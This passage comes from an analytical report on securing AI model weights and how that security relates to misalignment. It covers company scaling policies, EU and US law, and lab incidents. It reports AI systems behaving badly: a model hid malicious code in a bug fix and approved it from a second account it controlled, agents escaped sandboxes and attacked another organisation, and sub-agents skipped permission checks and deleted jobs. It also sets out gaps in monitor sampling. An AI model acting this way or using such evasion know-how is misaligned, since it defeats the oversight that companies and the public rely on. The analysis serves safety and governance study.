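of progress. A leaked method that cut training costs to a third would be worth almost five months, nearly the whole lead in the example above.

The same formula gives a crude check on the measured lags. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of about ten months. If distillation cut the computing power a rival needed by a factor of three, the lag would be about five months. Both results are close to the range in the table of lags, but spending is only a rough guide to how well a company trains its models.

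Rivals also learn from published work and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying others' methods can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A rival that learned a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Richer companies also copy useful ideas from their rivals.

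### How much of the lead weight security can protect

Weight security cannot make a lead longer than it would be without theft. At most, it protects the difference between the normal lag and the time a thief needs to get the model running. If that takes a month, the measured lags of 3 to 10 months leave 2 to 9 months to protect. The other ways of catching up remain open:

| How the rival catches up | What it gets | What it still needs | Does weight security help? |
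|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The model itself | Computers to run it | Yes |
| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | Its own model, computers and training time | No, but keeping the model internal does |
| Leaked know-how | Better methods for all its models | Computers, data, engineers and training time | A little, because weights can reveal some methods |
| Independent progress | A comparable model | Everything it takes to build one | No |

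A thief's computing power determines how quickly the rest of the lead disappears. Many organisations could afford the eleven chips needed to run one copy of a 2-terabyte model. But a company that uses the model for research may run many thousands of copies, and it needs more computers for the experiments those copies design. A thief with a tenth of that computing power could do far less research with the same model. Epoch AI expects that being able to run more AI researchers will become a larger advantage over the next few years.

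In the example, suppose a shortage of chips lets the thief advance only half as fast as the company normally does. During the four-month pause, the thief would gain two months and finish one month ahead instead of three. The company could pause for two months before the thief caught up. A criminal group would probably advance much more slowly and might prefer to sell the weights. A large state could advance faster by putting many of the country's chips into a single project.

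Security can also slow alignment research, which offsets some of the time it buys. Suppose that strict rules on sharing know-how lengthen a possible pause from four months to six but make alignment researchers work half as fast. They would get three months' worth of work done, less than they would have managed in the shorter pause.

Companies may not currently be able to protect much of their lead from a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this. If the report is right, neither company has reached a security level meant to stop states, and a long pause would depend partly on states not trying hard to steal the weights.

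### Which should come first

In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before Donald Trump's second term, Brundage argues that security is even more urgent than safety. He defines security as protection against both theft and tampering. His main reason is that much of the work is physical. Secure chips, data centres and a system of security clearances all take longer to build than the next generation of models. Safety research is mostly a software problem, so a reasonably safe model could later help make its successor safer.

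He also thinks that companies have too little reason to invest in security. A company pays for it and may lose ground to less careful competitors, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. He argues that nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place. He would still prefer to work on security and safety at the same time.

The physical work is a good reason to start early, but not a reason to give security most of the money or the best people. The builders who shield a data centre could not do alignment research. Companies face a trade-off between security and alignment when both need the same engineers, or when security rules slow researchers down.

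Brundage's expectation that models can take over safety research later is more doubtful, because it depends on the first capable assistant being "safe-ish". A misaligned assistant could sabotage the research meant to make its successor safe. Anthropic's tests failed to predict how Mythos 5 would behave in 2026, so companies can't assume that they will recognize a safe assistant. People have to do a good part of the alignment work before they can hand over the rest to models.

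Some alignment researchers want model weights to be secure enough, by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster, to have an 80 to 90 percent chance of withstanding a top-priority Chinese operation over two years. Soon afterwards, they would want similar protection for know-how, and against intruders who use the model on the company's own machines. A former security professional objects that nobody can protect a file in daily use that well, and that companies would never accept the isolation it requires. On this view, preparing for the aftermath of a theft makes more sense.

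One argument for putting misalignment first is that security keeps others from obtaining a misaligned model but does not make the model safe for its owner. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, which even perfect weight security would not provide.

Rivals may also catch up within a year anyway, and the time gained is useful for alignment only if the company spends it on alignment. Suppose that better security raises the chance of keeping the lead by 40 percentage points. If there is a 25 percent chance that the company would then pause, and a 20 percent chance that the extra months would be enough to fix the problem, security prevents a disaster in

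0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2 percent

of cases. These numbers are invented too, and they leave out the other benefits of security, such as keeping dangerous models from criminals. But they show how the two kinds of work depend on each other. If better research doubled the chance of a fix, the same security would be worth twice as much, while without any prospect of a fix the extra months would achieve nothing for alignment.

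Not everyone agrees that the spread of powerful models is bad. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged governments not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers. CBS News gives the example of Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work. Brundage accepts that giving everyone access is sometimes good, but wants companies to have the option of keeping a model secure, which a theft takes away.

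Others think companies alone can't stop powerful models from spreading, however good their security is. They expect several Western and perhaps Chinese groups to build equally powerful models within a year or two of the first, probably with the help of stolen weights or methods. They believe that if AI advances quickly, only strong intervention by the US government could stop the spread. The government might start its own project, or join forces with one company and hold the others back. If progress is slower, they think a single company might get far enough ahead to buy its rivals.

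They still want better security, because it reduces the number of groups that can steal or sabotage a model. A government that steals one would also have reason to keep it from terrorists. If they are right about the spread, the few months' lead that weight security can protect may be most valuable as time for governments to act. A company working alone would have to finish its alignment work before its rivals caught up.

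Which security measures a company should start first depends on how long each takes and how much it disrupts research. Secure chips and shielded buildings take a long time, so the company should start ordering and planning them now, and doing so doesn't get in the way of alignment researchers. Strict limits on who may discuss a method are quicker to introduce but slow research much more, so a company can put them off until a leak would take away time that it intends to use.

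## How company policies pair the two, and why they are discussed separately

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when a model needs stronger security and when it needs stronger measures against misalignment. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. In 2025 Anthropic required both kinds of protection for models that could automate AI research. Since 2026 it has promised the strictest measures only if its competitors are far behind or take similar care.

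### Two requirements for one threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains four thresholds of ability, each with its own required safeguards. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse |
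| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-4 safeguards against misuse (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | A written case about misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, which would protect against states | A similar case (expected) |

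For weapons, Anthropic paired security with safeguards against misuse, while for automated research it paired security with a written argument about misalignment, called an affirmative case. In it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence could include the model's capabilities, how well aligned it seemed, and how the company monitored it.

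Neither requirement could replace the other, so a company with strong security still had to make an argument about its model's goals. But Anthropic described the security requirement in far more detail. The ASL-3 security standard named the attackers it covered, called for tests by independent experts, and estimated how many employees should work on security, while the affirmative case had no comparable checklist.

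The rules on pausing were also more specific about security. Anthropic made a general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the detailed procedure, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. According to a footnote, Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready. This is reasonable for misuse, because customers can't use a model that is still in training, though a thief can already copy it. But a model can be misaligned during training, and the procedure did not require the affirmative case before training continued.

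Anthropic came close to applying the AI R&D-4 requirements in February 2026. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The report lists internal monitoring and security controls among Anthropic's protections, next to alignment audits, which made security part of the company's argument that a misaligned model would not cause a disaster.

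### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The only substantive change was to a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard does not have to protect against. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

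Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of threshold. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to allow this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it said the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

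The argument about weapons leaves out how much damage one theft can do. A company can usually fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't take back weights that an employee has published.

The argument about automated research is more surprising because the risk of misalignment becomes a reason to require less security. A model that works on AI research has legitimate access to sensitive systems, much like the insiders that Anthropic excluded, and many of the controls that hinder a dishonest engineer would also hinder the model. Under the change, the affirmative case was supposed to address the risk from such a model, but it would probably have had to rely on the same controls.

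### Plans and recommendations in version 3

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarizes version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Ability or use | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for all developers |
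|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Safeguards that are hard to get around; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong, applied to more uses | Similar measures to a higher standard, with security at roughly SL4 |
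| Models with sensitive access that could carry out sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that they won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Research on extreme security; central records of AI development; alignment assessments | Security at roughly SL4; controls on all insiders, including the chief executive; a strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

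Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least security against states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Under version 3, Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to complete ambitious security research, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risks, but says it can't guarantee a particular level of safety for such advanced AI.

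The recommendations also make the necessary level of security depend on politics. Developers would have to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. A treaty between the United States and China could therefore reduce the security both sides need, if each trusted the other to keep it.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. It had found the thresholds more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not strong evidence that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the studies finished. The company had also hoped that evidence from its tests would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Finally, it said that one company might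 be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This last reason applies to some extent to theft. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a state has a 60 percent chance of stealing from a company with weak security and a 20 percent chance with strong security. If all three have weak security, the chance that nobody loses a model is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. If one improves its security, the chance rises only to 0.8 × 0.4², or 13 percent. If all three do, it rises to 51 percent. But a company whose model is clearly better than the rest gains more from acting alone, since a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

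Anthropic's example of a requirement that a single company can't meet is less convincing. Anthropic cites RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. But the new policy recommends SL4, so the difficulty of reaching SL5 doesn't explain why Anthropic no longer promises SL4.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a "rather negative" initial reaction to the policy. It points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned SL4 into a recommendation. It also says that the company did not weaken any existing protections, and that it added public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals to compensate.

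Other critics object to the flexibility itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi writes that he still takes such documents seriously but no longer takes them literally. He expects that any frontier developer would change or get around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act on an obvious danger that its thresholds had missed. He still wants companies to keep to their thresholds even when that looks unnecessary, because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply.

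Both sides are partly right. Anthropic could not be sure of keeping its old promise, and admitting that is better than defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, an option it says it rejected. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop at a certain point if it lacked security against states, unless a competitor passed that point without similar safeguards. The new policy lets it continue past that point if it publicly explains the gap.

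### When Anthropic would still pause

An appendix to version 3.4 describes what Anthropic would do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
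- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its own work as needed.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing power and methods together normally produce a 9-fold gain per year, they would instead produce an 81-fold gain (9²).

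Anthropic may be close to this threshold. METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before is right at it, though the estimate used a different comparison period and had a wide range of uncertainty.

The first commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead, so a theft of its best model could end the commitment. A company with weak security therefore can't count on being able to keep its promise to stop and fix a misaligned model.

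Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its policy says the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That leaves the decision to whoever leads the company at the time, and they would be under heavy commercial pressure to continue.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both set thresholds for dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's policy does. DeepMind also has thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", which here means a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight. The table compares the third version of DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, with the second version of OpenAI's, from April 2025.

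| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger security | Help with weapons, hacking or harmful manipulation: about SL2. Accelerating AI research: about SL3. Fully automating it: about SL4 | A "High" rating in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement |
| What triggers misalignment measures | Instrumental reasoning; abilities in AI research | A "High" rating in hacking, before large-scale use inside the company |
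| Whether one depends on the other | No. Abilities in AI research call for both, while instrumental reasoning has no security level attached | No. "High" in hacking calls for both, while "High" in self-improvement calls for security |
| If competitors do less | DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

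Google DeepMind links weight security and misalignment measures most closely for AI research, as Anthropic did in 2025, and it states its security requirements in RAND's terms, which makes them easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI links the two for hacking instead, which is sensible because a model that can break into well-defended systems could also break out of its developer's. But OpenAI has said it meant the misalignment requirement only for models that can also work independently for long periods.

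Both policies treat SL4 security and a safety argument as separate requirements, and meeting one does not count towards the other. Keeping them separate prevents a company from using strong security to excuse a poor understanding of its model. It also means that neither policy addresses how one kind of protection can hinder the other, such as when an isolated network slows interpretability research.

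All three companies also allow themselves to do less if competitors are careless. Anthropic already had such an exception before version 3, in a footnote from October 2024.

OpenAI had to apply its policy in August 2026. According to Reuters, the company said on August 7 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached "Critical" in hacking, the rating above "High". It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. Later that month it also announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

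Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. The pause on August 7 was narrower, because work that met the new controls could continue. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began releasing Astra two days later, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

The Astra pause is still the clearest public example of a company delaying work on a particular model until security is better. The pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so the controls had to contain a model as well as keep thieves out. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after that attack, and the next version may link security and misalignment more closely.

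### How secure the companies are

None of this shows how well the companies protect their weights today. The best evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic is the Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, but it relies on unnamed sources, and other outlets' accounts of it differ slightly. Daily Sabah puts the companies "at or just below" SL3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. The difference matters because a company at SL3 is exposed mainly to states, while one below it may also lose its weights to a criminal gang.

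Anthropic's account fits the report fairly well. In August 2026 the company published its second Risk Report, covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered chains of software flaws. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. Since SL3 does cover insiders with access, a company that leaves them out would probably fall a little short of it.

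The Risk Report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Outsiders therefore know that more than half of the controls have some weakness, but can't tell whether the weaknesses are serious.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose own security varies. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. Its measures against misuse also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because closer checks on customers and answers that are less useful for distillation make it harder to get an unrestricted model in other ways.

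Intruders can use a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. But it learned from an outside tip, which suggests it might miss more careful intruders.

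### What the Risk Report says about misalignment

The Risk Report has a long chapter on misalignment but covers weight security in an appendix. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is attributes the increase mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled.

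That trick defeats a naive version of two-person approval, one of the main defences against human insiders. The check works only if the company can be sure that the two accounts belong to different people, which is one reason to require physical security keys.

Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", and raised the estimate as a precaution. According to Zvi's summary, the argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known faults, unknown faults that would show up in many situations, and unknown faults that appear only in certain situations. For each kind,

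risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that other measures fail to prevent.

Alignment training mainly lowers the chance. Security lowers the unprevented share, for example by stopping a model that tries to copy itself. If better containment cut that share from 50 to 5 percent, it would reduce the risk tenfold without improving the model's behavior. The formula puts both kinds of work into one calculation, but nobody can measure its inputs precisely. Zvi calls it an accounting identity and doubts that it is much use.

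The Risk Report considers self-exfiltration as one of eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect an escape and limit the damage. Zvi is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from escaping. He points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's incident led it to search its records.

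Gaps in the monitoring support his doubts. Anthropic checks all the traffic in some categories but only 0.2 percent in the one where the hacking incidents occurred. If a monitor samples 0.2 percent of exchanges at random, the chance that it checks at least one exchange from an incident is about 18 percent for an incident of 100 exchanges (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and 86 percent for one of 1,000. The monitor would still have to recognize the problem in the exchanges it checked.

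In another incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. Human intruders could have used the same gap, so closing it would have been worthwhile as protection against either intruders or misaligned AI.

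The company also has a model more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls it Model 2, the name used in the Risk Report. Anthropic uses it only internally, so customers can't misuse it and rivals can't distill it. The remaining dangers are mostly that someone steals it or that it misbehaves inside the company. Security and measures against misalignment therefore reduce the risk from such a model far more than safeguards against public misuse do.

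### Why security and misalignment are discussed separately

People offer several explanations for the separation, and the companies' documents support some of them better than others.

The simplest explanation for discussing the two separately is that security specialists think about human attackers, while alignment researchers think about the model. This fits the thresholds well, since Anthropic's recommendations for misaligned models include no security level and Google DeepMind sets none for instrumental reasoning. But it fits the recommended measures much less well. To prevent sabotage by a model, Anthropic recommends compartmentalization, restricted access and code review, all of which a security team would also recommend against a dishonest employee.

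Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, still has separate headings for security and alignment, but a goal it calls "eyes on everything" falls under neither. By January 2027, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Anthropic has therefore begun to treat the model as an insider in its monitoring plans, though its ASL-3 security standard does not include the model among the attackers it covers.

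Part of that gap is historical. Companies first wrote these policies mainly to address misuse, and they included security because a thief could misuse a stolen model. In the background section of its 2025 policy, Anthropic gives a system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk. Misuse was still the focus in the May 2025 footnote, where Anthropic decided which insiders mattered for weapons by asking how many people would end up misusing the model.

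The original 2023 policy addressed more than misuse. It also linked self-exfiltration to security, with a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, which would have required stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic loosened this link by turning the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought those abilities justified ASL-3.

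A plausible reason the two are discussed separately is that they belong to different professions, but the documents contain little direct evidence for this. Security engineers and alignment researchers usually have different training and read different work. The Roadmap says that many goals require people in different departments to coordinate "across reporting lines", and Anthropic hopes that public targets will make them do so. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' forbidden messages in May, but the people who dealt with the crash in July did not understand the messages. One would expect this kind of failure when the people who know about the models are not the people responsible for incidents, though it can also happen within a single profession.

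The boundary is also becoming less clear in daily work. Anthropic's monitoring system sends about 50 suspicious records a week to researchers in AI control, a field that tries to keep models safe even if they are misaligned. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking that system, as a security tester would attack a network, and found several new weaknesses.

Secrecy explains more about why the two subjects are discussed separately in public than about how companies work on them. Alignment researchers can publish a model's bad behaviour and let others test their explanation, but a security team that published its weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic removes details of its current protections from the public Roadmap for this reason. Outsiders can therefore use detailed incident reports to discuss Mythos 5's behaviour, but they depend on general descriptions and anonymous sources to discuss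 the security of the weights.

This contrast is fading too, because alignment teams now have to keep secrets from models. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public Risk Report, partly to keep them out of future training data, where a model could learn from them how to avoid being caught. Since July, Anthropic's own policy has also required it to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Tighter secrecy may protect the company from both spies and models, but it means fewer people can check the argument about misalignment for mistakes.

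The difference in timing is probably the hardest cause to remove. A company can test a new model for misalignment within weeks and repeat the tests for the next one. Security against states requires buildings, chips and networks that take years to prepare. If a company tests its models every six months and needs two years to build a secure site, it has to start building four rounds of testing before a model turns out to need the site. A company can therefore promise to add signed code or better passwords once a model crosses a threshold, but by then it is much too late to start on SL4 or SL5. This is a good reason to plan security by date, as Anthropic now does in the Roadmap, and to assess alignment for each model.

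In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a study of extreme security from mid-May to the end of September because it needed the resources for more ordinary improvements. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they slowed work down, but had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolation soon.

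On the same day, Anthropic retired the only goal listed under alignment in its Roadmap. It said it had achieved much of that goal, and that an extra check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It is still deciding on its next alignment goal. The main security goal, a broad strengthening of Anthropic's internal systems, is due on July 1, 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline.

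## What laws require and what only governments can supply

A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has done eight times, so a policy protects model weights only as long as the company wants it to. Laws are harder to change, but the main European and American laws on frontier AI leave it to developers to decide which attackers to defend against. Even a developer that chose to defend against the strongest states would need a government's help, because governments control some of the records, equipment and information that SL5 requires.

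### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It doesn't define "adequate", so independent experts drew up a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

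The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on weights. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". States are covered only by that last phrase, so a company has to include them only if it expects them to attack, and it makes that judgment itself.

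The attackers the Code names roughly match those in RAND's SL3. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled they are, so one company could plan for a lone hacker and another for a ten-person syndicate, and both could claim to have covered outsiders. The main check on weak goals is that each company must report its goal to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must also explain how its defences meet the goal and how far they follow relevant guidance, and the Code cites RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance.

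An annex lists the defences. The company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model, and an alarm goes off if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. At least every six months, it checks which people and programs are allowed to access the weights. The annex also mentions limits on output and, "as appropriate", confidential computing. A company may replace any of these with another measure that serves the same purpose, and may introduce them in stages as its models improve.

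The duty ends for a model once its weights are public, or once anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible, since thieves have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by 3 to 10 months, so the duty could end for a leading model within a year. Its weights might still reveal methods that the company uses in newer models.

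### Models as insiders in the Code

The annex includes "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among insider threats. This is clearer than Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which leaves models off its list of attackers. However, the annex's four measures against insider threats address models less fully than its definition does. Two of them, background checks and staff training, concern people. The other two are sandboxes to prevent self-exfiltration and company checks of training data for tampering to prevent sabotage.

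OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, so a sandbox alone is a weak defense against self-exfiltration. Checking training data might catch an outsider who planted something in it, but it would not catch a model that falsifies an experiment's result.

The Code covers misalignment more fully outside the security annex. "Loss of control" is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among its possible causes. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they have set themselves and justified to the AI Office.

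The Code entitles evaluators, where appropriate, to the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, and it describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must have their own security rules, and the company must consider how evaluators' access could endanger the model and protect the evaluation accordingly. The Code therefore addresses the possible conflict between security and access for alignment work, which the policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't, but it leaves the company to resolve it.

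### What Brussels has enforced

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

The European Commission sent AI companies two sets of requests, one about copyright and training data and the other about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The second set went to some of the most advanced developers, whom the Commission has not named. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, but according to Mondaq, that number refers to the copyright set. Euractiv's *L'UE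 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also treats the copyright requests as separate. The number of companies that have had to answer questions about security is therefore unknown, and probably well below 30.

A request for information sets a deadline and includes a warning that the company may be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. It is not an accusation of wrongdoing. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model.

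In October the AI Office went further and began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks by their agents, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Office sent both companies questions about the incidents and will draw on a panel of scientific experts. These steps concern what models did to other organisations. None of the reports mentions a fine or a finding that a company had failed to protect its weights adequately.

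The investigation has also exposed a dispute about when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the European market.

This reading would leave a large gap in the Act's coverage of weight theft. If an American company trained a model, used it only internally, and had the weights stolen, the Act might not apply until someone used the stolen copy in Europe, because the model had neither escaped nor reached the market. Yet signatories to the Code commit to protecting unreleased weights throughout a model's life. A signatory may therefore have promised more than the Commission is ready to enforce. The gap is widest for internal models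 that automate research, which are the main focus of the SL5 draft.

Checking a company's claims also takes specialists. When the experts who led the chapter's drafting handed it over in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay technical staff much more than usual.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. It requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a required level of security, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans modest, because falling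 short of a published plan risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also addresses misalignment by requiring the framework to explain how the company handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law's incident-reporting rules are in one respect stricter about deceptive models than about theft. A company must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. But it must report a model that deceives the company to escape its controls even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a foreign state stole a model and quietly used it for research, the theft might therefore never be reported.

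New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but its main duties don't begin until January 1, 2027. Companies can comply with several of these laws using one document, and METR (2025) has written a template that marks which passages come from the European Code and which from SB 53. Using one document saves work, but it will probably also lead companies to describe their security in similarly general terms everywhere.

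### What a company can't get by itself

The table lists the main ways a company trying to meet SL5 voluntarily would depend on a government.

| What SL5 calls for | What a company can do alone | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff | Interviews, references and lawful commercial records | Official records and investigators |
| Encrypted links between sites | Devices tested to a public standard | Devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) |
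| Trustworthy chips | Supplier checks, X-rays and sample tests | Access to factories approved for defence work |
| Warning of attacks | Monitoring its own network and staff | Intelligence on what foreign agencies are planning |
| Realistic tests | Hiring commercial testers and former officials | Attacks by serving intelligence and military hackers |
| Defence against armed attack | Guards, strong walls and keys that it can erase | Soldiers, police and deterrence |

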